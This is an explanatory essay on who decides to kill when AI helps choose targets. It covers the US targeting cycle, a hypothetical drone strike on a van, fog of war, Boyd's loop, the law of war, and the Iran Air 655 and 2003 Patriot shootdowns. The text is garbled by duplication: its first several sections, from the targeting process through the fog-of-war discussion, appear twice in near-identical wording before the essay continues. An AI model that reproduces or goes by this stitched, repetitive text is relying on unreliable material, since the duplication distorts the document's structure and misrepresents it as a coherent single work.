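# Who decides to kill when AI helps choose the targets: command and control under uncertainty and time pressure

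## How a strike decision is made, and what uncertainty does to it

In targeting, armed forces choose what to attack, rank the possible targets and match each one to a weapon or another response. Military staffs long did this with maps, card files and discussion. They now also use software that searches satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals for possible targets, and some weapons can pick out a target after launch without further instructions. A person in uniform still holds the authority to use force. Soldiers call the exercise of that authority command and control, which NATO defines as the "authority, responsibilities and activities" of commanders in directing forces and carrying out orders (quoted in Trabucco and Larsen, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*).

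What that authority means in practice depends on how a strike comes about. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American military's general manual on targeting, divides the process into six phases. A commander sets objectives and guidance. Staff develop and rank targets, and specialists work out which weapons could have the intended effect on each. The commander approves a list and assigns forces to it, units plan and carry out the attacks, and analysts assess the results. The fifth phase, in which the attacks happen, contains a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. People usually mean this shorter sequence when they speak of the targeting cycle, or the kill chain.

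### Planned targets and targets that turn up

Deliberate targeting deals with targets that staff know about and prepare in advance. Some have a fixed time of attack, while others are held on call until the commander locates them. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. These are either known targets that nobody had chosen for that day's list or targets that nobody expected to find there. Because the difference is timing, the same rocket launcher can be either kind of target, depending on whether an analyst found it last month or this morning.

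The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general intelligence standards to both kinds of target, but allow that staff short of time might describe a dynamic target in less detail before the attack. A target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for striking it. People have to judge whether there is enough, and they judge differently when they have ten minutes rather than ten days.

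Dynamic and deliberate targets are also prone to different errors. A dynamic target comes with recent images but little background information, while the extensive file on a deliberate target may be out of date. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes Israeli systems that "bank" targets ahead of a conflict, in AI-enabled databases that track and update thousands of them. Such a database is useful only as long as its updates keep up with changes at the target sites.

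### A van outside an apartment block

In a hypothetical case, an air force is hunting rocket crews in a city when a drone's camera shows two men loading long crates into a van outside a five-storey apartment block. The van was not already on a target list, so this is dynamic targeting.

The sensor operator, who steers the camera, and an analyst who watches the feed are responsible for finding the van. So far it is only an emerging target, the American term for a detection good enough to look into. The analyst can pass it on for quick action, hand it to the slower planners, keep looking or drop it. Software is already prominent at this step. The US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, uses image-recognition models to search live drone and satellite video and puts a yellow box around each possible target on screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*,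 an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS cites a reporter's account that the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The software can recognize the van, but it can't detect whether the crates hold rockets, because they are shut.

Fixing the van means establishing what it is, exactly where it is and how long it is likely to stay. The analyst now needs positive identification, which must be based on observed characteristics of the target, such as its appearance or electronic emissions. Suppose a phone that intelligence officers link to a rocket crew was active in the block last night. Software can connect that record to the van in seconds. Anthropic's language model Claude did work of this general kind in the Iran war of 2026. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, by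 the CNN reporter Sean Lyngaas, cites several people familiar with US operations who described tools like Claude sifting satellite and signals data to flag potential targets for commanders. Connecting the phone record to the van does not establish whether the phone's owner is one of the two men.

NATO allies have not fully agreed on which step of the targeting process should include identification. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy insisted that identification belongs in the fix step only for dynamic targets. Planned targets would then be identified earlier, possibly by people who never see the video from the day of the strike.

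During tracking, the sensor operator keeps the camera on the van, perhaps with software that follows a moving object from frame to frame, and updates the estimate of how long the chance to strike will last. If the van goes under a flyover and a white van comes out, the operator must decide whether it is the same one. If the track breaks, staff will probably have to repeat the fix step, and perhaps the find step as well.

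Most of the people involved join at the fourth step, which is also called "target". An operations officer checks that the van meets the commander's criteria. A legal adviser (a judge advocate in the American forces) advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and against whom forces may fire, and who must approve it. Weapons specialists propose a bomb and a fuze. Someone estimates how many civilians the blast would kill or injure. That depends on how many are at home on a Tuesday morning, which a camera above the roof cannot show. A commander then approves or refuses the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow this decision to be purely numerical. If the expected harm exceeds the limits for the theatre, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides.

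They also admit that this step can be slow because there are so many requirements. Software saves a great deal of clerical time here. A Maven user can select the boxed van and compare nearby strike options on the same screen, by time to strike among other things. Lyngaas reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a promotional video that staff used to do this across eight or nine systems, "literally moving detections left and right". A program can also instantly search the no-strike list, the register of protected places such as hospitals and schools, but it will find the clinic on the ground floor of the block only if somebody has added it to the list. According to one national reservation to the NATO doctrine, a place may be on the list for policy reasons, so attacking it would not necessarily break the law.

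In the engage step, the order goes to the shooter, here the crew of a second aircraft. The crew must receive and understand the order, which a dropped radio link can prevent. Throughout the attack, the people controlling it keep checking that the target is still the one they approved. Some weapons carry their own recognition software. The American LUCAS attack drone, which US forces first used in February 2026, steers by recognising objects in its camera's view, whereas older designs fly to fixed coordinates (Csernatoni, 2026, *The Fog of AI War*).

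Assessment begins with the same camera, which an analyst uses to confirm the impact and make a first estimate of the damage to report. Commanders do not normally order a second attack based on this estimate alone, though they may after a confirmed miss. Software can compare pictures from before and after the strike, but people who died inside the block may not appear in either.

A single aircraft with both a camera and a missile may go through all six steps by itself, with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". RUSI judges that the other extreme, a network connecting any sensor to any decider and any weapon, is still more a guiding vision than an operational reality. Outsiders can't easily tell how real units divide the work between those extremes, because the detailed American manual, ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures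 for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

### Fog of war

Nobody in this story has seen inside a crate. The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz would have thought that normal. In *On War*, which he worked on in the 1820s, he estimated that clouds of uncertainty hide three quarters of the things on which action in war depends. A more recent translation has "fog" instead of "clouds", and "fog of war" is now the usual name for uncertainty about the enemy, one's own forces and the surroundings. But Kiesling (2001), writing in the US Army journal *Military Review*, found only one passage in the book that uses fog for the ambiguities of war, and argued that Clausewitz gave uncertainty no more weight than danger, exertion, suffering or chance.

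The uncertainty around the van comes from several places, and they need separating because they have different cures.

Information may be wrong, or correct but out of date. Clausewitz thought most reports in war were false, and he considered an officer lucky when they contradicted one another, because the contradiction prompted a check. He thought it much worse when each report supported the last and added detail, until the officer had to decide in haste and the decision soon proved foolish. This is a real risk in the van case. The phone record, an informant's tip and a database entry all point to a rocket crew in the block, and they look like three separate sources. But if the database entry came from the informant, and the informant had only heard about the phone, all three come from one source. Software that combines many feeds can quickly show that reports agree, but unless it also records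 where each item came from, the analyst cannot tell independent confirmation from repetition.

Communications can fail, so that information someone in the force already has does not reach the people who need it. A sensor operator may see a school bus pull up while the link to the aircrew is down. Or headquarters may have learned an hour ago that families from a neighbouring district had moved into the block, but the message has not reached the people watching the van. Better sensors and better image recognition do not solve this problem.

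Commanders also have to decide under time pressure. Clausewitz wrote that in the course of action, events press for an immediate decision and leave no time to look for fresh data, often not even enough to think properly. When the van's engine starts, the commander has to choose between acting on the information available and losing the target, even though that information may be good as far as it goes and every radio may work. Faster processing helps here if the staff use the minutes they gain to look again, but they can also use them to strike the next target.

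More information does not reliably reduce uncertainty either. Clausewitz noticed that new facts often increase doubt, because they arrive piecemeal and each one disturbs the plan again. Csernatoni argues that AI has produced a new kind of fog of war, one of surplus, in which scores and target lists arrive faster than anyone can evaluate them. The surplus seems to me the older part of her point, since officers were overloaded with reports before AI.

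## How a strike decision is made, and what uncertainty does to it

Targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack, rank the candidates and match each one to a weapon or some other response. Staffs long did this with maps and card files. They now also use software that searches satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals for possible targets, and some weapons can pick out a target after launch without further instructions. A member of the armed forces still holds the authority to use force, and soldiers call the exercise of that authority command and control. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) quotes NATO's definition of the term as the "authority, responsibilities and activities" of commanders in directing forces and carrying out orders.

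The extent of that authority depends on how a strike comes about, which involves more than one officer's decision to fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American military's general manual on targeting, describes a process in six phases. A commander sets objectives and guidance. Staff develop and rank targets, and specialists work out which weapons could have the wanted effect on each. The commander approves a list and assigns forces to it, units plan and carry out the attacks, and analysts assess the results. The fifth phase, planning and carrying out the attacks, contains a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. People usually mean this sequence when they speak of the targeting cycle or the kill chain.

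### Planned targets and targets that turn up

Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff know about and prepare in advance. They schedule attacks on some and keep others on call until the commander locates them. Dynamic targeting covers targets that come up during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. These may be known targets that nobody had chosen for that day's list, or targets that nobody expected to find there. The same rocket launcher could fall into either category, depending on whether an analyst found it last month or this morning.

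The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general intelligence standards to both kinds of target, but allow that staff may describe a dynamic target in less detail before the attack because they have less time. A target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for striking it. People have to judge how much is enough, and they judge it differently when they have ten minutes than when they have ten days.

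The two kinds of target also lead to different errors. A dynamic target comes with recent images but little background information, while the extensive file on a deliberate target may be out of date. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a paper from a British defence think tank, describes Israeli systems that "bank" targets ahead of a conflict, in AI-enabled databases that track and update thousands of them. Such a bank is useful only as long as the updates keep up with changes on the ground.

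### A van outside an apartment block

In an imagined case, an air force is hunting rocket crews in a city when a drone's camera shows two men loading long crates into a white van outside a five-storey apartment block. The van was not on a target list, so this is dynamic targeting.

The sensor operator, who steers the camera, and an analyst, who watches the feed, are responsible for finding the van. It is so far only an emerging target, the American term for a detection good enough to look into. The analyst can pass it on for quick action, hand it to the slower planners, keep looking or drop it. Software is already prominent at this step. The US military's Maven Smart System, a Palantir product, uses image-recognition models to search live drone and satellite video and puts a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does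 It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS cites one reporter's account that the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The software can identify a van, but it can't detect rockets inside the shut crates.

Fixing the van means establishing what it is, exactly where it is and how long it is likely to stay. The analyst now needs positive identification, which must rest on observed characteristics of the target, such as its appearance or electronic emissions. Suppose a phone that intelligence officers link to a rocket crew was active in the block last night. Software can connect that record to the van in seconds. Anthropic's language model Claude did work of this general kind in the Iran war of 2026. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, by the CNN reporter Sean Lyngaas,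 cites several people familiar with US operations who described such tools sifting satellite and signals data to flag potential targets for commanders. Connecting the phone record to the van does not establish whether the phone's owner is one of the two men.

NATO allies did not fully agree on where identification belongs in the targeting process. In a reservation to NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine, Italy insisted that it belongs in the "fix" step only for dynamic targets. On that reading, planned targets are identified earlier, possibly by people who never see the video from the day of the strike.

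During tracking, the sensor operator keeps the camera on the van, perhaps with software that follows a moving object from frame to frame, and updates the estimate of how long the chance to strike will last. If the van goes under a flyover and a white van comes out, the operator must judge whether it is the same one. When the track breaks, staff will probably have to repeat the fix, and perhaps the find as well.

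Most of the people become involved at the fourth step, which is also called "target". An operations officer checks that the van meets the commander's criteria. A legal adviser (a judge advocate in the American forces) advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire, at whom, and with whose approval. Weapons specialists propose a bomb and a fuze. Somebody estimates how many civilians the blast would kill or injure. This depends on how many are at home on a Tuesday morning, and people indoors cannot be counted from overhead video. Then a commander approves or refuses the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow this decision to rest on numbers alone. If the expected harm exceeds the limits for the theatre, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

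This step can be slow because it has so many requirements, and software saves a great deal of clerical time. A Maven user can select the boxed van and, on the same screen, compare nearby strike options by time to strike and other measures. Lyngaas reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a video posted by Palantir that staff used to do this across eight or nine systems, "literally moving detections left and right". A program can also instantly search the no-strike list, the register of protected places such as hospitals and schools, but it will find the clinic on the ground floor of the block only if somebody has added it to the list. An attack on a listed place does not always break the law, because a place may be listed for reasons of policy, according to one national reservation to the NATO doctrine.

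In the engage step, the order goes to the shooter, here the crew of a second aircraft. The crew must receive and understand it, which a dropped radio link can prevent. Throughout the attack, the people controlling it keep checking that the target is still the one they approved. Some weapons also carry their own recognition software. *The Fog of AI War* (Csernatoni, 2026) describes the American LUCAS attack drone, first used by US forces in February 2026, which recognises objects in its camera's view instead of relying on fixed satellite coordinates.

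Assessment begins with an analyst, who uses the same camera to confirm the impact and make a first estimate of the damage, then reports it. Commanders do not normally order a second attack based on this first look alone, though they may after a confirmed miss. Software can compare pictures from before and after the strike, but people who died inside the block may not appear in either.

A single aircraft with both a camera and a missile may carry out all six steps itself, with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". At the other extreme, a network would connect any sensor to any decision-maker and any weapon, but RUSI judges that this remains more a guiding vision than an operational reality. Outsiders can't easily tell how real units divide the work between these extremes, because the detailed American manual, ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics,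 Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

### Fog of war

Nobody in this story has seen inside a crate. Clausewitz, the Prussian officer who worked on *On War* in the 1820s, would have thought that normal. He reckoned that clouds of uncertainty hide three quarters of the things on which action in war depends. A more recent translation uses "fog" instead of "clouds", and "fog of war" is now the usual name for uncertainty about the enemy, one's own forces and the surroundings. But Kiesling (2001), in the US Army journal *Military Review*, found only one passage in the book that uses fog for the ambiguities of war, and argued that Clausewitz gave uncertainty no more weight than danger, exertion, suffering or chance.

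The uncertainty around the van comes from several places, and they need separating because they have different cures.

Information may be wrong, or accurate but old. Clausewitz thought most reports in war were false, and he considered an officer lucky when they contradicted one another, because the contradiction prompts him to check them. He thought it much worse when each report supports the last, until the officer is pressed into a hasty decision that soon proves foolish. This could happen with the van, where the phone record, an informant's tip and a database entry all point to a rocket crew in the block. They look like three sources, but if the database entry came from the informant, and the informant had only heard about the phone, there is only one. Software that combines many feeds can quickly show that reports agree, but unless it also records where each item came from, the analyst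 cannot tell whether the reports are independent or repeat the same source.

A communications failure can keep information from the people who need it. The sensor operator may see a school bus pull up while the link to the aircrew is down. Or headquarters may have learned an hour ago that families from a neighbouring district had moved into the block, but the message has not reached the people watching the van. Better sensors and image recognition do not solve this problem, because somebody in the force already has the right information.

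Commanders are also short of time. Clausewitz wrote that in the course of action they must decide immediately, with no time to look for fresh data and often not enough to think properly. When the van's engine starts, the commander has to act on the available information or lose the target, even if that information is good as far as it goes and every radio works. Faster processing helps here if the staff use the minutes they gain to look again, but they may instead use them to strike the next target.

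More information does not reliably reduce uncertainty either. Clausewitz noticed that new facts often increase doubt, because they arrive piecemeal and each one disturbs the plan again. Csernatoni argues that AI has produced a new kind of fog of war, in which scores and target lists arrive faster than anyone can evaluate them. The newer part of her argument concerns what she calls "manufactured clarity", in which an analyst who would once have had two conflicting reports now sees a single score, and so has nothing to prompt a check. She writes as a commentator and offers no measurements of her own, but the mechanism is easy to imagine.

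### Why armies prize speed

Armies accept the risks of haste because acting faster than the enemy gives them an advantage. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described decisions in battle as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Here, observing means watching through the drone camera. Orienting means making sense of what it shows, which draws on everything the analyst already believes about vans, crates and that neighbourhood. The decision and the strike follow, and the results of the strike start the loop again. Both sides go through this loop, and the faster side changes the situation before the slower one has made sense of the last change, so the slower side keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. The rocket crew have a very short loop because they only need to hear the drone and drive off.

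Lyngaas reports that retired General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, who oversaw the American bombing of Iran in 2025, has said that Central Command built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", and that his successor was using it in 2026. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but many teams work at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone looked at each target.

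The argument for speed based on Boyd's loop has a weak point in the loop's second step, orientation. A staff that mistakes a plumber's van for a rocket crew's gains nothing by striking sooner. Speed is most valuable when the threat is unmistakable, as with an incoming ballistic missile, and least valuable when the target is hard to identify.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff seek speed through organisation as well as technology. They write that the key to catching a fleeting target is "performing as much coordination and decision making as possible in advance". They would also give authority to whichever headquarters has the best information and a direct line to the crew, and they expect an on-scene commander who knows the senior commander's intent to decide faster. This is the reasoning behind mission command, the practice of giving subordinates an aim and limits and letting them decide how to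 act.

A major watching the feed might then approve the strike on the van without involving a general. The major knows the street but may not know about the families who moved in. The general has to decide beforehand how much risk to civilians is tolerable, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow a higher level of risk when the target is a weapon of mass destruction in a major war.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

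So far a person has approved the strike. Maven is a decision-support system, which means it gathers data and proposes or ranks targets, while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Trabucco and Larsen see a shift from AI inside single weapons towards systems that help with planning and targeting at all levels of command. This shift is a reason to give decision support at least as much attention as autonomous weapons.

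Three phrases describe how much control a person has over an attack. With a person in the loop, each attack needs that person's approval. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks unless somebody stops it. Out of the loop means that nobody can step in. These phrases describe only the final moment, so an officer who has studied the block for two hours and one who has had fifteen seconds with a yellow box are both in the loop. A person on the loop can stop an attack only while the radio works, so an enemy jammer can move that person out of the loop without anybody on the attacking side choosing it.

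Decision support carries its own risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to assume all is well because it gives no warning, when other evidence should raise doubt. Trabucco and Larsen list this bias among the risks of AI in command, alongside opaque commercial models, data poisoned by an enemy, and more data than the people responsible for overseeing it can handle. Only experiments can show how strong the bias is.

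An autonomous weapon still leaves some decisions to people. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that states may lawfully use such weapons in many situations, provided that they follow steps like those in NATO's doctrine and that people still decide when and how to use each one. On that view, people decide earlier, and each decision covers more possible targets. Whoever releases a weapon over this city to hunt for rocket vans decides at once about every white van in the district, including those nobody has seen yet.

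### The legal minimum

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets the basic rules for attacks in wars between states. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but states widely accept its core rules on attacks as customary law that binds everyone.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at military targets, which include a van full of rockets but not one full of curtain rails. Applying this rule requires target discrimination, the practical task of telling a lawful target from civilians, protected places and friendly forces. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that attackers expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. So attacking a van that certainly holds rockets may still be unlawful while the block behind it is full of civilians.

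The precautions in Article 57 are duties of conduct that fall on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and refrain from a disproportionate attack. The attackers must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Less is feasible when time is short, so an analyst can do less to verify a van with its engine running than one that will stay parked all day.

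When it is doubtful whether a person is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as a civilian. Article 52 has a similar presumption for buildings that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes. The treaty gives no percentage for how much doubt is enough. Targeting software may produce a percentage, and somebody then has to choose the score above which the force will act. Whoever chooses it is deciding how much doubt about a human being is tolerable, and may do so months before anyone sees the two men with their crates.

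### How much the last approval settles

By the time the commander looks at the van, other people have already settled much of what the decision depends on. Staff have written the criteria that make a rocket crew's vehicle a priority. Soldiers and engineers have settled what the software marks and how it displays it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) recounts how Maven, for example, took shape in exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran with technology companies. An analyst has linked the phone to the block. Someone has guessed how many residents are at home, and nobody has recorded the clinic. None of these people would say that they decided to kill anyone. The commander does decide that, but sees only a summary of their work.

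In deliberate targeting, summarizing information for the commander is official procedure. Specialists condense each target folder into a short brief, and the commander, who usually hears a summary of the plan, approves, rejects or amends a whole list of targets. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the steps for planned targets on the day of the attack "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", though in some cases they lead to a change or cancellation.

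CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, concluded from recent battlefield experience that control over the trigger pull alone will not adequately protect civilians, and that safeguards are also needed in targeting practice, policy and testing. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, likewise argues that targeting practice should be at the core of any analysis of human control over weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its blog post *Autonomous weapons* (2018), calls abstract concepts "of little use" if they ignore the operational context.

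Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in 2026 that "humans make decisions", which would be true in the van example whatever the outcome. Csernatoni compares the human in the loop to a signature on a document, legally traceable but irrelevant to the content. That comparison fits a hurried approval well. She also argues that the old fog of war left the chain of responsibility intact and that AI breaks it up, but this overstates how intact the chain was before AI. Under the American manual of 2018, intelligence officers, planners, lawyers and several headquarters already share the work of a strike. Software adds developers and data engineers, and it can leave everyone involved less time to question the others.

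The final approval can still matter, because it is the last point at which someone with authority can raise something new, such as the school bus, the families from the next district, or the suspicion that this is a different white van. A commander who can get ten more minutes of video and can accept losing the van still has a decision to make. But when the commander has only a yellow box, a running engine and no one to call, others have already made most of that decision.

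## Two air-defence shootdowns: Iran Air 655 in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Air-defence crews have even less time than the people watching the van, so armed forces gave them computers early. Two of their failures are unusually well documented. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Vincennes crew misreported correct data from their computer, whereas the Patriot crews accepted their computers' misclassification of friendly aircraft.

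### Seven minutes over the Gulf

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers for tracking aircraft and guiding missiles. Aegis could follow many contacts at once, but it could not tell what type of aircraft they were. The crew relied partly on IFF (identification friend or foe) for that. In IFF, a ship sends a radio query and a transponder on the aircraft automatically answers with a code. Civil and military aircraft both answer in Mode III. Mode II is a military mode, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could use it.

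Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry, whose findings appear in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar tracks and many of the operators' button presses, but not those made at the captain's console.

Iranian gunboats had fired on the Vincennes's helicopter that morning, and at 10:13 local time the ship and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on two groups of boats. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. Iran had also moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and the air force. Flight 655 took off from there at 10:17, 27 minutes late, on a scheduled trip to Dubai.

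| Local time | What the ship's systems recorded (distances in nautical miles) | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | A contact over the runway, 47 miles away at 900 feet, answering in Mode III with code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy", as orders require for every track from Iran. Several men believe they hear a report of an F-14. |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable. |
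| 10:19 | About 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning, on a military frequency. |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still Mode III only | The identification supervisor sees a Mode II code associated with Iranian F-14s and announces a possible F-14. Another operator tags the track "F-14" on a large screen. One of the ship's two guns jams. |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-warfare officer tells the task force commander that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. Another officer jumps up and says it may be a commercial aircraft. The captain raises a hand to acknowledge him. |
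| 10:22 | 20 miles, 9,000 to 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire. A radio warning now addresses an "Iranian F-14". |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, then 14 miles, 12,000 feet | Towards the end of this minute an operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending. |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots at missile launch | The captain turns the firing key five seconds into the minute. Operators later recall altitudes between 6,000 and 8,000 feet, and one recalls 445 knots. |

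The first missile hit 21 seconds after launch. The airliner was at 13,500 feet, still climbing, and inside its assigned corridor.

### How the crew came to see a fighter

The Mode II code probably came from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. When the identification supervisor selected the airliner on his console, his IFF equipment was set to accept replies from the area around the runway. He had to move that area by hand to follow the airliner, and for almost 90 seconds he didn't. Radio signals were carrying unusually far that morning, so an aircraft on the ground could have answered, and he took the reply to be the airliner's. Aegis never attached the code to the track, but from then on the men around him believed they were tracking an F-14.

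The altitude error is harder to explain. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, so he heard it from people who read it off small displays at their consoles. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped manage the air picture, had a display that showed the aircraft climbing steadily, but in the last half-minute before the decision he reported that it was descending. He repeated this at every gap in the talk on the internal circuit, and towards the end he was shouting.

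Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist how this could happen. They attributed it to "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the coordinator was convinced an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously distorted what he read to fit that belief. They blamed stress and fixation on the task. This is a plausible reading of the testimony, but they arrived after the hearings had closed and could not test it. Fogarty also allowed for a simpler mistake. The coordinator may have called out the falling range and his listeners may have taken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers himself. Some of the crew's memories were of events after the missile hit. One supervisor remembered 7,800 feet at a range of six miles, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the hit, as it fell towards the sea.

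The crew's account reached the public before anyone read the tapes. The ship's report put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots (about 510 miles an hour). Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

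Someone on board should have caught the error. Captain Will Rogers had moved his most trusted air-warfare officer to a seat beside him and left a less experienced one in the post that normally coordinates the ship's air defence. The trusted officer had to advise the captain, direct the air picture for the whole force and talk to headquarters by radio. A glance at his display would have shown him that the aircraft was climbing. He explained afterwards that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Three other men backed the report of a descent, though Crowe was not sure they had reached that view independently. The same problem arose with the van outside the apartment block, where three reports might all have come from one source.

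The American reviewers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, wrote that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe said neither error was critical. He argued that without the F-14 label, the contact would still have been an assumed enemy that flew straight at the ship and answered no warnings. He also argued that an attacker at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have reached the ship.

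Crowe may be right that Rogers would have fired anyway, but his argument is hard to reconcile with Fogarty's view that altitude is one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, noted that the same aircraft was at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. His decision was easier because the airliner was not heading for his ship.

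### What the captain could decide alone

Rogers did not need permission to defend his ship. The rules of engagement let a commander on the scene declare an aircraft hostile if there was no time to consult superiors. He normally had to identify it positively first, but not if it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. The navy had revised these rules after an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in May 1987, killing 37 sailors, and had made clear to commanders that they did not have to wait for the other side to shoot. Aboard the Vincennes, only Rogers and his tactical action officer could release weapons.

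He still consulted the task force commander, who agreed and told him to warn the aircraft first. The commander could not independently check the identification because his headquarters had no usable live data link. He knew only what the Vincennes had told him, that an F-14 was coming.

The warnings gave little more protection. Fogarty counted nine, five of them on a military distress frequency that airliners were not expected to answer. Most identified the aircraft by its course and speed as measured from the ship, or simply called it an Iranian fighter. Investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, found that only one request was specifically coded for the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. They also found that the Vincennes could not listen to the pilot talking to air traffic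 control. American ships in the Gulf each had one radio for the civil band, which they kept on the distress frequency, and changing its preset channels could take more than an hour. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency because he was busy with the climb and two control centres.

Fogarty calculated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Crist judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft came within about ten miles. For most of that time Rogers was watching the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. Fogarty credited him for holding fire at 20 miles, when he had clearance to shoot, and concluded that nobody in the navy had been negligent.

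The Pentagon faulted the air-warfare officer for not verifying what he told the captain, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. A memo in another released copy of the file, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, arguing that the ship had destroyed the airliner in Iranian airspace. Fogarty acknowledged that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters during the gun battle, although its crew had said in some warnings that it was in international waters.

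### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each radar track by flight path and other characteristics, including whether the object responds to IFF. The crew can run the system in semi-automatic mode, in which a person orders each launch, or in automatic mode, in which it fires at tracks it has classified as threats unless an operator stops it. The time available to stop a launch depends on the target, and may be a few seconds against a ballistic missile.

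The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves and had about one minute to decide, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British board of inquiry. The aircraft was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March and had just begun its descent, at a little under 18,000 feet. The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They queried its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, got no answer and fired. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

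The board traced the wrong symbol to the computer's criteria. These were very broad because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met the criteria. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The crew's IFF query was not an independent check on the computer, because the system already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of the characteristics for recognising hostile missiles. When the crew queried again, they again got no reply and took this as confirmation.

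The Tornado did not identify itself because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the encrypted signal, Mode 4, before the engines started, and found it working. The aircrew had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but could use it only if they knew that theirs had failed. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, but it may have made no difference, because a power failure might have disabled Mode 1 as well.

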